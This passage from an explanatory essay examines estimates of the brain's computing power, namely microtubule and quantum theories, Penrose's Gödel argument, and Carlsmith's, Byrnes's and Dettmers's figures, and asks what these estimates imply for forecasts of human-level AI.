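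The correction is reasonable, but it leaves the superposition hundreds of times too short for a 25-millisecond cycle. To close the gap, Hagan and colleagues relied on further protection, such as a layer of ions around the tube, ordered water inside the cell and a form of built-in error correction. No one has measured any of these protecting a superposition in a neuron. In *On the potential of microtubules for scalable quantum computation*, Nick Mavromatos, Andreas Mershin and Dimitri Nanopoulos (2025) used a different model, in which water inside the tube protects the quantum states, and calculated that these could last about 10^−6 seconds. They hold that this is long enough for useful computing, but it is well short of what Orch OR needs, and it also comes from a model that still needs testing.

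Even if neurons did compute in this way, that wouldn't produce a new figure in FLOP/s. *Conduction pathways in microtubules, biological quantum computation, and consciousness* (Hameroff, Nip and colleagues, 2002) suggests that protein states may resemble quantum bits, or qubits. But the number of ordinary operations a qubit replaces depends on the task. Quantum computers have an enormous advantage at factoring large numbers, a smaller one at searching through unsorted possibilities, and no known advantage at many other tasks. People are very bad at factoring large numbers, so their abilities offer no obvious sign of quantum computing. No ordinary computer could fully simulate 2×10^10 linked qubits, but an AI system would need such a simulation only if human abilities depended on the linked qubits.

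### What recent experiments found

Since the early 2020s, several experiments, most of them on light, have given supporters of Orch OR new results to cite. Tubulin contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits some of it as fluorescence. In *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures* (2024), Nathan Babcock, Philip Kurian and colleagues looked for superradiance, a quantum effect in which many molecules share one excitation and release it together, faster than any would alone. They simulated networks of more than 100,000 tryptophans, then measured how much of the absorbed light real samples re-emitted as fluorescence. Separate tubulin dimers re-emitted about 11% and assembled microtubules about 18%. The increase fits their prediction that an ordered structure fluoresces more efficiently.

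This is evidence that a quantum optical effect can survive at room temperature in a large protein structure. But the samples were purified proteins under an ultraviolet lamp, and the experiment didn't test whether microtubules store or process information. Superradiance also speeds up the release of energy, so it doesn't show that a superposition could last for milliseconds. Kurian used the result in *Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe* (2025) to argue that cells could process information far faster than chemical signals allow. The argument rests on a physical limit on how fast a quantum system can change state, and nobody has observed a cell computing at that speed.

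In an earlier experiment, reported in *Electronic Energy Migration in Microtubules* (2023), Aarat Kalra and colleagues excited tryptophans with ultraviolet light and found that the energy travelled about 6.6 nanometres through the tube, further than they had expected from standard theory. Two anaesthetics, etomidate and isoflurane, shortened the distance. Supporters of Orch OR see this as a clue to how anaesthetics remove consciousness. That distance is modest as a basis for computing, since it is less than the length of one tubulin dimer, about 8 nanometres.

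Sana Khan, Michael Wiest and colleagues tested the link to anaesthesia in living animals in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (2024). They injected male rats with either epothilone B, which enters the brain and stabilises microtubules, or an inactive solution. The rats then breathed 4% isoflurane, and the team timed how long they took to lose the reflex that turns them upright. Rats given epothilone B took 69 seconds longer on average, a large difference compared with the variation between animals (1.9 standard deviations).

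The result suggests that microtubules play some part in how isoflurane works. It provides little evidence of quantum effects, because stabilising microtubules could also change transport inside the cell, the release of chemicals at synapses or the way the drug reaches its other targets. The study measured the loss of a reflex, which researchers use as a sign of unconsciousness, so it has no direct bearing on how much the brain computes.

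Physicists have also tested the idea that gravity causes collapse. In the version that Lajos Diósi developed independently of Penrose, collapses make charged particles jitter and give off faint radiation. Sandro Donadi and colleagues searched for this radiation with a germanium detector deep under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy (*Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, 2021). They didn't find as much as the simplest version of the theory predicts. In 2022 several members of that group, with Maaneli Derakhshani, applied the result to Orch OR and judged Orch OR highly implausible if it depends on that simplest version. Penrose has replied that collapse in his own version produces no such radiation. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out Orch OR, but Orch OR would need a theory of collapse that is harder to test. Hameroff's and Tuszynski's totals treat microtubules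 as ordinary computers and don't involve collapse, so the experiment doesn't affect them.

### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

Penrose wanted new physics, independently of microtubules, because he thinks human mathematicians can do something no computer can. He looked to the physics of collapse to explain this ability, and set out the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), building on a 1961 paper by the philosopher John Lucas. Quantum computing couldn't explain such an ability, because an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, given enough time and memory.

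The argument uses a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. It applies to any fixed set of rules for proving statements about whole numbers that a computer could follow. Call the rules F. If F is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, there is a true statement that F can't prove. This statement, G(F), amounts to "F does not prove this statement". Penrose then reasons as follows:

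1. Suppose that F captures everything a mathematician could ever establish.
2. The mathematician trusts her own reasoning, so she believes that F is consistent.
3. She follows Gödel's proof and concludes that G(F) is true.
4. But F can't prove G(F), so she has established something that F can't, which contradicts step 1.

Penrose concludes that no set of computable rules captures mathematical understanding.

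The standard reply to step 2, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam had made by 1960, is that Gödel's theorem shows only that G(F) is true if F is consistent. A computer can prove that conditional statement just as well as a person can. To conclude that G(F) itself is true, the mathematician has to know that the rules behind her own reasoning are consistent. Those rules might be too complicated for her to recognise or check, and people do contradict themselves. Penrose answers that mathematicians can find and correct their errors, so the argument should apply to what they could establish in the ideal case. But he still needs them to be certain that their ideal reasoning is consistent, which is the point in dispute.

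Most philosophers and computer scientists who have written about the argument reject it. Carlsmith notes Penrose's and Lucas's scepticism but assumes, as most scientists do, that a sufficiently powerful computer could perform any cognitive task the brain can. He considers only non-quantum computers. Even if Penrose were right, the limit might have little practical effect. For a program the size of a brain, G(F) would be too long for any mathematician to write down, and an AI system wouldn't need to prove it to do a mathematician's ordinary work.

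### What supporters concluded about AI

Hameroff told Skeptiko that AI researchers were assuming about 10^15 operations per second for the brain, and that his own figure, based on counting tubulins, pushed the goalpost for human-level AI "way, way downstream into the future". He gave no date in the interview. His conclusion also assumes that AI systems must reproduce what microtubules do, but his calculation gives no reason to think so.

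Hameroff's later work makes a different objection, that computation alone can't explain conscious experience. According to Singularity Weblog, he came to this view after ending his 1987 book *Ultimate Computing* with a vision of downloading human consciousness into large arrays of microtubules. In *The brain is both neurocomputer and quantum computer*, a reply to critics, he describes Orch OR as compatible with ordinary neural computing, with quantum processes in connected dendrites acting as an input layer to the brain's network. A machine without those processes might therefore lack experience but still do much of what people do, and brain compute estimates concern only what a machine can do.

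Penrose thinks that genuine understanding requires consciousness, and that more FLOP/s would never be enough to produce it. He allows that people might one day build an intelligent device that uses the same physics as the brain, but that would depend on a theory of wave function collapse that physicists don't yet have.

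## Which measure of the brain does an AI forecast need?

Hameroff estimated how much computing happens in microtubules and assumed that an AI system would need the same amount. The argument from complex dendrites also leaves this assumption unsupported. "The brain's compute" can mean several quantities, and each is relevant to a different forecasting question.

| Quantity | Forecasting question | Effect of complex neurons |
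|---|---|---|
| FLOP/s to simulate the brain's biology | When could a computer run a copy of a brain? | Raise it directly |
| FLOP/s to do the brain's tasks by any method | When could a computer run an AI as capable as a person? | Raise it only if no simpler method works as well |
| Total FLOP to find such a system by training | When could developers afford to produce that AI? | Raise it only if the AI needs similar complexity while it trains |
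| Memory and bandwidth (how fast data can move) | What hardware could hold the AI's knowledge and use it quickly enough? | Raise it only if dendrites store learned information |

Complex neurons matter most for brain emulation, running a program that copies a brain closely enough to behave as the original would. If a dendrite affects when its cell fires, the program has to reproduce that effect unless someone can show that it makes no difference. The compute an emulation needs also depends on its purpose. Carlsmith points out that people might simulate a brain to develop drugs, to learn how it works or to get tasks done, and that these purposes require different amounts of detail. AI forecasts are usually about getting tasks done, by whatever method works.

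### Enough bricks and necessary bricks

In Carlsmith's bridge analogy, counting the bricks in an old bridge shows how many are enough to build one, but not the minimum. Suppose a builder counts 100,000, and a second count finds a thousand times as many, most of them hidden inside the piers. The builder can no longer be sure that 100,000 is enough, but he hasn't learned that it is too few. The hidden bricks may hold the bridge up, or they may be there because of how the original builders worked. Discoveries about dendrites similarly weaken the case that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, without showing that an AI system needs more.

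An argument for later AI needs an estimate of the minimum compute required. If a task is impossible below some number of FLOP/s, nobody will build a machine that does it until that much compute is available. Knowing that an amount is enough is much less useful for predicting dates, because somebody still has to create the software. Carlsmith also notes that it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than that it is required.

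### What "equivalent to the brain" could mean

Carlsmith found that people often talk about the FLOP/s "equivalent" to a brain without defining the phrase. This is like asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge, which makes little sense until the person asking says what they want to know. Carlsmith sorts the possible meanings of the phrase into four groups.

One measure is the least compute needed to do the brain's tasks by any method. The brain is only indirect evidence of this minimum, since the best possible program might work quite differently.

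Another meaning also requires the program to resemble the brain, and someone then has to decide how closely. A program could divide work between two halves as the brain's hemispheres do, yet operate nothing like the brain within each half. The problem arises even for machines that engineers fully understand. Carlsmith gives the example of the game Donkey Kong running on an MOS 6502, an early microprocessor. To play the game "the way the chip does", a program might have to copy every transistor, only the logic gates, or only the overall design. Each choice takes a different amount of compute, and none is uniquely correct.

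Carlsmith gives probabilities for one brainlike model. It has a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, with roughly the same roles as their counterparts in the brain.

| FLOP/s needed to run the model | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| Below 10^13 | about 15% |
| 10^13 to 10^15 | about 30% |
| 10^15 to 10^17 | about 30% |
| 10^17 to 10^21 | about 20% |
| Above 10^21 | about 5% |

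So he sees only about a 25% chance that a program would need more than 10^17 FLOP/s, even if it has to follow the brain neuron by neuron. He also finds it very plausible that the job doesn't require modelling every neuron.

Another approach is to consider systems that a particular process, such as evolution or current training methods, could find. Within this approach, Carlsmith prefers to ask how many FLOP/s the first human-built system to do these tasks will use, because this bears most directly on when such systems will arrive. He thinks AI programs that already do part of what the brain does are especially relevant to this figure, and that the mechanisms inside neurons are less relevant.

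The remaining group treats the brain as a computer with a rated speed, like the V100 chip's 10^14 FLOP/s. Counting the brain's operations doesn't produce a rating, because the total depends on which events count as operations. Ion channels open and close far more often than spikes reach synapses, and there is no obvious reason to count one and not the other. Carlsmith suggests imagining an ideal programmer who could use the brain for any task, and asking how much compute the most demanding useful task would take. This method gives the correct 10^14 FLOP/s for a V100, but applying it to a brain requires a line between programming the brain and rebuilding it. Carlsmith thinks it may be possible to draw that line but doesn't attempt to.

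### Is the brain's method hard to beat?

An estimate of the brain's own compute would matter much more if nobody could improve on the brain's methods. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, told Carlsmith he expected that for at least some tasks, the brain's methods are close to maximally efficient and use most of the brain's resources (conversations summarised in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano*, 2020).

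An AI that matches people at everything has to do those tasks too. If every method of doing them takes about as much compute as the brain's, the brain's compute is close to the minimum for matching people at everything, however little compute the AI needs for the rest. If the brain's method relies on complicated dendrites, their complexity raises that minimum. Christiano's claim, which Carlsmith reports but doesn't investigate, is about a broad range of tasks, done usefully on the full range of inputs a brain could receive.

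This is the best reason to keep a brain estimate in an AI forecast, but Christiano's other views count against the highest estimates. He was very confident that the brain uses at least ten molecules of ATP, the fuel cells run on, to do the equivalent of one FLOP. The brain can use at most roughly 2×10^20 of these molecules per second, which would limit it to the equivalent of 2×10^19 FLOP/s, a hundredth of the estimate that models each neuron as a seven-layer network.

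He also compared how fast brains and chips move data. By his rough estimate, the brain sends about 10^9 bytes per second over long distances and 10^11 between nearby neurons. A V100 exchanges 3×10^11 bytes per second with other chips and 10^12 with its own memory. If the brain moves data no faster than the chip, a reasonable first guess is that it does arithmetic no faster either, which would put it at 10^14 FLOP/s or less. AI Impacts compared the brain with supercomputers in a similar way and got 10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith hasn't checked either estimate closely and gives them little weight.

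It's also unclear whether the tasks the brain does efficiently are the ones that matter for a forecast. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, quotes Christiano's 2018 remark that playing chess much better than a human takes a brain far smaller than an insect's. Human brains have had little time to evolve for science, and Christiano thought it conceivable that an AI only as smart as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would beat people at both.

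The neuroscientist Eric Jonas was more sceptical about the brain's efficiency. He thought biological mechanisms were likely to be far from maximally efficient, but he also rejected the idea that their basic units are simple (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor Eric Jonas*, 2019). A cell can be both complicated and inefficient, so finding more activity inside neurons doesn't show that a machine would need to match it.

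### Copying the algorithm instead of the cells

Byrnes thinks 10^14 FLOP/s is a "very conservative upper bound" on what a human-level AI would need. He sets a high standard, doing science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, but allows researchers about three years to refine the method after finding it.

He starts from Carlsmith's simplest calculation but uses only the low end of its synapse range, 10^14, because most neurons have fewer synapses than the large pyramidal cells of the cortex. This gives 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. He allows only 1 FLOP per spike, partly because of a published model in which dendritic spikes perform little more than ANDs and ORs, although he strongly suspects that real dendrites do other things too.

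Byrnes then argues that the true requirement is much lower. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator that is multiplying them, which takes far more computation for the same answer. Similarly, he expects a programmer who understood the brain's learning algorithm to reduce the computation, perhaps by a factor of 100, by not simulating neurons. That would lower the requirement to between 10^11 and 10^12 FLOP/s.

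Game consoles show how much computing power a less exact imitation can save. The Super Nintendo, released in 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. In the 1990s, ordinary computers running at 25 megahertz could imitate it well enough to play its games, though a few games needed patches. In 2011, an almost perfect imitation needed a computer running at 3 gigahertz, a thousand times the console's speed. A program that simulated individual transistors couldn't run Pong, a game from 1972, at full speed on the fastest computer of 2011.

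The programmers of those imitations could look up what the console's chips were for. Nobody has that information about the brain, so nobody knows which details of a neuron a program can leave out. Byrnes admits that he gives no justification for the factor of 100. His main worry about his estimate is that researchers will miss an important principle the brain uses and make up for it with far more compute. His figure is therefore the amount of compute that would be enough after researchers discover how the brain works, and he can't say when that will happen.

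### Storing what a brain knows

Byrnes gives a 75% chance that a single gaming computer with an RTX 4090, a graphics card that performs 8.3×10^13 FLOP/s, could run such an AI at human speed. Whether a computer can do this depends on its memory as well as its arithmetic speed. If each of the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses needs one byte, storing them all takes 100 to 1,000 terabytes, or the built-in memory of about 3,000 to 30,000 V100s. Carlsmith cites a brain simulation by Izhikevich, who didn't have the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the synaptic weights, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

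Byrnes originally put the information in an adult brain at no more than about 10 gigabytes. His argument uses GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020:

1. GPT-3 would probably fit into 100 gigabytes with little loss.
2. It holds perhaps 100 times as much knowledge of language and facts as any person, so a person's share is about 1 gigabyte.
3. About a tenth of the cortex stores knowledge of this kind, so the whole cortex stores about 10 gigabytes.

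That works out at about a thousandth of a bit per synapse, whereas a 2015 study that Carlsmith cites found that a synapse can store at least 4.7 bits. Byrnes explains the difference by noting that synapses calculate as well as store information. For example, each small patch of the visual cortex probably has to learn separately to detect edges, while an artificial network can store one edge detector and apply it to the whole image.

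Critics persuaded Byrnes to raise his limit to 100 gigabytes in 2024. One had reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. An AI that needed all 100 gigabytes would no longer fit into the RTX 4090's 24 gigabytes of memory, though Byrnes says his estimate had enough margin to allow for the change.

Another objection is that a compact store of knowledge is slow to use. One commenter argued that the brain saves computation by spreading its knowledge over a huge number of synapses and using only a few at a time. Graphics chips are built for calculations that use every number at once, so running the same circuit on them would take about 10^17 FLOP/s. A program that skipped the inactive synapses would still have to fetch about 10^14 bytes per second from memory, 100 times the memory bandwidth of an RTX 4090. Byrnes replied that if the brain saved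 computation this way, it should do more thinking per FLOP than GPT-3 does. By his rough figures it does less, and by the commenter's it does about the same.

The most important objection, raised by other commenters, is that a learner benefits from much more capacity than it needs to store what it ends up knowing. Byrnes came to agree. He now pictures the cortex tracking a vast number of possible ideas about the world, almost all of them false, in case evidence builds up for one of them. This would explain why developers get better results by training a large network and then compressing it than by training a small one.

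He kept his 75% estimate anyway. He guesses that less than 1% of the spikes arriving at synapses relate to these unlikely ideas, so a program could do the rest of its work from a compressed copy. But he also thinks a real human-level AI must keep learning while people use it, so it couldn't discard the spare capacity after training. It's unclear how much it would need to keep.

Dendrites matter only a little in this dispute. They could store extra information if learning determined which branch each synapse formed on. Spieler and colleagues' Branch-ELM has 45 branches, so recording a synapse's branch would take about 5.5 bits. Added to the 4.7 bits for the synapse's strength, this would roughly double the memory needed per synapse. A complicated response that is the same in every neuron of a given type would add almost nothing, because a program could store it once.

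### From running to training

Training an AI system means running it over and over. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, for example, played about 5 million games of Go against itself while it learned. A brain estimate therefore affects an estimate of training compute by informing how much compute each run needs. Carlsmith wrote his report partly to inform Ajeya Cotra's work on when developers could afford to train different kinds of AI.

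The simplest way to turn a brain estimate into training compute is the lifetime anchor, which multiplies the brain's FLOP/s by the length of a human upbringing. With a round figure of 10^9 seconds, about 32 years:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

2×10^21 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 2×10^30 FLOP

A thousand V100s at full speed would finish the smaller calculation in about four months and the larger one in more than 600,000 years. The whole difference comes from assuming that the AI must do the seven-layer network's arithmetic for every neuron in every second of its training.

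The anchor also assumes that the AI learns as much from each second of experience as a person does, and it leaves out whatever evolution contributed before birth. These assumptions may affect the forecast even more than neuron complexity does. Byrnes points out that raising a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain compute as one year of the engineer's work. He cites an estimate by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, that training an AI might take several hundred million times as much compute as using it for a year.

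The two ratios differ by about seven orders of magnitude, which is more than the factor of two million between the brain estimates of 10^15 and 2×10^21 FLOP/s. Byrnes has no firm explanation. He mentions one from the researcher Carl Shulman, that a human-sized brain would keep benefiting from millions of years of experience, but our ancestors died long before that for unrelated reasons. Byrnes thinks this is probably partly right but doubts that it explains most of the difference.

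## Which forecasts put human-level AI far off because neurons are complex?

Very few dated forecasts of human-level AI rest on the complexity of neurons, and none rests on that alone. The closest is *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I* (2015), an essay by the machine learning researcher Tim Dettmers. He argues that a technological singularity, the supposed point at which AI surpasses people and starts to improve itself rapidly, is unlikely this century because neurons are complex and computer hardware is improving more slowly. Most other sceptics who mention the brain's complexity argue that it will take a long time to understand the brain. Faster computers would help overcome the obstacle Dettmers describes, but they might not help researchers understand the brain.

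### From dendritic spikes to 10^21 FLOP/s

Dettmers was responding to Kurzweil, who, according to Dettmers, expected brain-scale computing by about 2020 and human-level AI by about 2030. Dettmers objects that Kurzweil relied on the neuroscience of 2005. He estimates that knowledge in the field doubles about every year, so neuroscientists in 2005 knew only about 0.1% of what they knew in 2015. These figures are hard to take literally, but he is right that Kurzweil's main estimate leaves out what dendrites do.

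His replacement starts from the linear-nonlinear-Poisson model, a standard description of a neuron. In this model, the neuron filters and sums its inputs, a nonlinear function turns the result into a firing rate, and the cell fires at random at that rate. Dettmers adds a similar filtering stage in the dendrites, which makes the neuron look like a convolutional network, a type of artificial network used mainly for images. Such a network slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across an image and computes a weighted sum at every position. A further step, max-pooling, keeps only the strongest response in each neighbourhood. He compares a dendritic spike to max-pooling because the spike amplifies signals in neighbouring branches, and concludes that one neuron resembles a small network with two convolutional layers.

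He then chooses a filter size for each of two cell types in the cerebellum, the tiny granule cells and the very large Purkinje cells that collect their output. The filter's three dimensions stand for branches, dendrites and time. He allows five time steps because people need roughly 80 to 200 milliseconds, or two to six frames of video, to recognise an object.

| Input | Granule cells | Purkinje cells |
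|---|---|---|
| Number of cells | 50 billion | 100 million |
| Filter size | 3 × 4 × 5 | 10 × 1,000 × 5 |
| Synaptic inputs per cell | 15 | 100,000 |
| Time steps | 5 | 5 |

His total for the brain is 1.075×10^21 FLOP/s. The Purkinje cells alone come close to it if each one applies its whole filter to every input 200 times per second, the average firing rate he quotes:

10 × 1,000 × 5 = 50,000 weights in the filter

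100,000 inputs × 5 time steps = 500,000 input values

50,000 × 500,000 × 2 FLOP × 200 per second = 10^13 FLOP/s per cell

10^13 FLOP/s × 10^8 cells = 10^21 FLOP/s

This is a reconstruction, and Dettmers may have combined the numbers differently. The same method gives about 10^17 FLOP/s for the 50 billion granule cells, or 0.01% of the total.

### Weak points in the estimate

The reconstruction is so high because a convolutional network applies its filter at every position. A synapse stays in one place on its dendrite, so a program should need to weight each input only about once. Doing that for 500,000 values would take 2×10^8 FLOP/s per Purkinje cell and 2×10^16 FLOP/s for all of them, 50,000 times less than the reconstruction. A commenter named Rick made the related point that a neuron acts more like a single filter than a whole convolutional layer. Dettmers agreed that this was the best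 interpretation and that it would change his estimate, but thought his overall point still stood.

The estimate's reliance on the cerebellum is an equally serious problem. The cerebellum's Purkinje cells make up about 0.1% of the brain's neurons. Dettmers writes that the cerebellum carries out almost all of the brain's computation, while the cerebrum, which includes the cortex, carries out "almost all important functions". He defends including the cerebellum by citing its connections with most of the cortex and evidence linking it to non-verbal intelligence. But if the cerebrum carries out most of the important functions, an AI system could match most human abilities without most of the computation in his estimate.

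The cerebellum's energy use also counts against the figure. By the earlier calculation from Landauer's principle, an ordinary computer would need about 20 watts to perform 10^21 FLOP/s even with perfect efficiency, and the cerebellum uses less than 2 watts.

Another commenter, Takuya Matsuda, described a 2016 simulation of a cat's cerebellum at the Japanese research institute RIKEN. It ran a billion neurons in real time on a computer capable of 2×10^15 FLOP/s. Scaling that up to the 69 billion neurons of a human cerebellum gives about 1.4×10^17 FLOP/s. Dettmers replied that such models are too simple to reveal what the brain is doing. That's a fair objection, since nobody has shown that the simulated cerebellum could do a real one's job, but the same is true of his own model.

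An average of 200 spikes per second is probably several times too high for the Purkinje cells that dominate this estimate, which are unusually active and often fire tens of times per second. The error would be much larger for the whole brain, where 200 is at least 200 times any rate in Carlsmith's range and far more than the brain's energy supply allows.

Dettmers calls his total a lower bound because it leaves out gene regulation, glia, signals that travel back into the dendrites and much else. It would be a lower bound only if no model using less compute could do the same job. A commenter, Anton, objected, much as Carlsmith does with his chip example, that the compute needed to model a transistor doesn't show what the transistor can compute. Dettmers thought this was "quite right" but still considered a rich model reasonable, because processing that looks useless may be part of how a brain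 finds useful ideas.

Unlike most people who cite complex neurons, he also argues that an AI system would need to match the brain's compute. Brains consume so many calories, he reasons, that evolution must have made them highly efficient, and it's arrogant to expect better algorithms from people who don't yet know how the brain learns. The argument has some force, but evolution optimised for energy use, not FLOPs. A dendrite can combine its inputs with almost no extra energy as current flows through it, while a computer has to calculate the same result step by step. A brain that used calories with perfect efficiency could therefore still take a lot of compute to copy.

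### From 10^21 FLOP/s to a date

Dettmers used the Chinese supercomputer Tianhe-2, then the fastest in the world by the usual ranking, as his hardware baseline. He measured its speed with HPCG, a benchmark that requires a lot of communication between processors and so resembles real scientific programs more closely. Tianhe-2 reached 0.58×10^15 FLOP/s on HPCG, which would have to double about 21 times to match his brain estimate. He gave three dates for reaching it, depending on how long each doubling takes. The last column of the table shows what each schedule implied for 2025.

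| Time per doubling | Date for 10^21 FLOP/s | Implied HPCG speed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 year | 2037 | 4×10^17 FLOP/s |
| 1.8 years | 2053 | 3×10^16 FLOP/s |
| 3 years | 2078 | 6×10^15 FLOP/s |

Dettmers called the first schedule Moore's law, although that name usually refers to the number of transistors doubling every two years. He thought the slowest schedule might be the most accurate, because the speed of connections between computers doubled only about every three years. None of the three dates falls after 2100. To reach a date after 2100, he added that deep learning would run more slowly than the benchmark and that the brain might need more computing power than he had estimated. In a November 2017 comment, he wrote more firmly that AI as capable as a person would take at least a century, and that he personally expected it to take much longer.

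The top HPCG score has since grown at a rate between those in his two slower schedules. In June 2025 the leading machine, El Capitan in California, reached about 1.7×10^16 FLOP/s, 30 times Tianhe-2's speed. The top score has therefore doubled roughly every two years, and at that pace it would reach 10^21 FLOP/s in the late 2050s.

His claim about deep learning has held up badly. He expected AI training to run well below HPCG speeds because machines would have to pass huge numbers of parameters to each other. In 2024, Meta reported training its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips that each sustained around 4×10^14 FLOP/s, or about 6.5×10^18 FLOP/s in total. That is nearly 400 times El Capitan's HPCG result. Meta's chips used less precise arithmetic than the benchmark does, but the lower precision is enough for training.

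Some of his predictions about abilities can also be checked. In the essay, he said he could tell by looking at an unfamiliar plant how much water and sunlight it needed, and predicted that deep learning systems wouldn't manage this "for quite some time". Ordinary AI assistants now give such advice from a photograph. In a reply to a commenter, he expected that the machines of 2035 would still have no significant intelligence and would give only narrow responses in narrow contexts. In January 2026, in *Use Agents or Be Left Behind?*, he recommended that AI agents write more than 90% of all code and text, and described how they helped him draft a four-page grant proposal in about an hour and a half. These agents don't meet his definition of human-level AI, but "narrow" doesn't describe them well.

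### The same conclusion without the neurons

About five years after the essay, Dettmers wrote on the forum LessWrong that his opinion hadn't changed and that human-level AI would be physically impossible on classical computers. He still compared machines with the brain, which he said does far more computing on 20 watts than silicon ever will. But most of his reasons were now about hardware: the size of atoms, the removal of heat, the speed of light and the difficulty of connecting many chips. He expected at most about two more orders of magnitude of capability. He saw quantum computing as the only possible way past these limits, and he wasn't sure it would help.

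In December 2025, Dettmers published *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, which no longer bases its argument on dendrites. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI with the full range of human abilities.) Neurons appear only in a passage on how food supply limits the number a primate can have. Dettmers now argues from the physical limits of computing. He says that arithmetic on a chip takes few resources, but moving data to the arithmetic units takes more and more by comparison. He thinks that graphics chips reached their best performance for the money around 2018, and that later gains came from improvements that can't be repeated, such as using fewer bits per number. Since steady progress needs exponentially growing resources, he expected only one or two more years of scaling.

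The computer scientist Dan Fu disagreed with Dettmers on a podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling*, partly because existing chips still have a lot of unused capacity. Some of the disagreement about AGI also comes from how it is defined. Dettmers counts a system as AGI only if it can do physical work too, and he expects robots to improve slowly because data from the physical world is expensive to collect.

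His conclusion grew stronger, from unlikely this century to never, while he dropped the estimate based on neurons. That suggests his argument rested mostly on hardware limits from the start. The 2015 numbers fit this, since even his full estimate of 10^21 FLOP/s gave a date of 2037 if computers kept doubling in speed every year.

### Complexity as an obstacle to understanding

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves made a different argument in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a 2011 article in MIT Technology Review. They were also replying to Kurzweil, who had put the singularity at around 2045. According to AI Impacts, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that developers could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating brains, or creating something equivalent from scratch. They thought science would have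 to speed up enormously for anyone to understand the brain well enough by 2045.

They called the obstacle the "complexity brake". In the passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that scientists find more variation among the brain's neurons the closer they look, so the brain gets harder to understand as they learn more. They expected the singularity to be a very long time coming, and ended the article by predicting that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether it was near.

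This argument depends on neuron complexity, but not on the brain's FLOP/s. If a neuron turned out to need a thousand times less computing than people had thought, Allen and Greaves could still say that nobody knew how to program it. Their argument is vulnerable on the option of building AI from scratch. Developers of modern AI systems don't write down how to recognise a face or translate a sentence. They train a network on examples, and often can't explain how the result works. It isn't yet clear that training can lead to human-level AI, but it has produced a great deal of useful software without a theory of the brain.

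Kurzweil replied in the same magazine a week later. He argued that the brain can't be as irregular as Allen and Greaves suggested, because the genome has to contain its design and holds far too little information to specify every connection separately. He estimated that the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes. He concluded that much of the brain must consist of patterns repeated many times, as in the cerebellum, and that scientists need to work out each pattern only once. This is a good answer to the claim that every circuit is unique, but it is weaker as a forecast, since a short description can still be very hard to decipher and an adult brain also contains what it has learned.

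Cannon (2011) argued in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that understanding isn't necessary, because scanning technology lets people model and simulate systems they don't understand. If human-level AI arrives this way, neuron complexity again affects how much compute is needed, because someone who can't tell which details matter has to simulate all of them. The high estimates of brain compute would then be relevant in a way they aren't for AI that works by other methods.

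In *The Singularity Is Far*, a 2011 essay for Boing Boing, the neuroscientist David Linden also objected to Kurzweil's timetable. He accepted that biologists were collecting data at an exponentially growing rate, but argued that their understanding was growing only linearly. Like Allen and Greaves, he based his scepticism on the pace of science. A larger estimate of what neurons compute would strengthen his case only if it also meant that neurons were harder to understand.

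Other sceptics put human-level AI far off for reasons that don't depend on the brain's complexity. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam argued that human-level AI wasn't close because hardly anyone had an incentive to build it.

### High estimates without dates

In his 2002 paper *How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation*, Paul Thagard argued that chemical processing inside and between neurons contributes to thought, and that computers were therefore much further from the brain's computing power than Kurzweil had assumed. Thagard's reasoning about proteins is the same as Dettmers's about dendrites. But his estimate depends on treating each protein as a processor, and it contains the arithmetic error described earlier. Thagard also didn't forecast when human-level AI would arrive. Hameroff said that his count of tubulins pushed human-level AI far into the future, but he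 gave no date either.

Press coverage of the 2021 study by Beniaguev and colleagues raised similar expectations. The most direct example is *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power* (Nautilus, 2021), by the cognitive scientist Jim Davies. He suggests thinking of many of the brain's neurons as deep networks with five to eight layers each. If that is right, he writes, the brain can compute much more than people thought, and simulating it at a biological level will take "staggeringly large" resources.

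The article is about how much computation it takes to simulate brains, although its headline suggests a reason why AI is behind people. Davies calls the result bad news for scientists like himself, who want to model human minds to understand them. He makes no prediction about AI and doesn't argue that an AI system would have to simulate neurons. He also expects later designs to imitate neurons faster than the seven-layer network, and the much smaller ELM neuron did so two years later. Quanta Magazine's longer article on the study doesn't use it to predict a date for human-level AI either.

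Mark Gubrud, a commenter on the 2015 essay, made much the same distinction. He accepted Dettmers's method as a rebuttal to people who expect human-level AI to come from uploading or simulating a brain, but not as a rebuttal to AI in general, because engineers look for efficient solutions with the technology they have.

### Complex neurons and early dates

Kurzweil grants that neurons are complex but still expects human-level AI soon. His upper estimate of the brain's speed, which allows for dendrites, is 1,000 times the one he used for his forecast, but he expected computing power to grow so fast that using the higher estimate would push his forecast back by only a few years. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he repeated his long-standing dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity.

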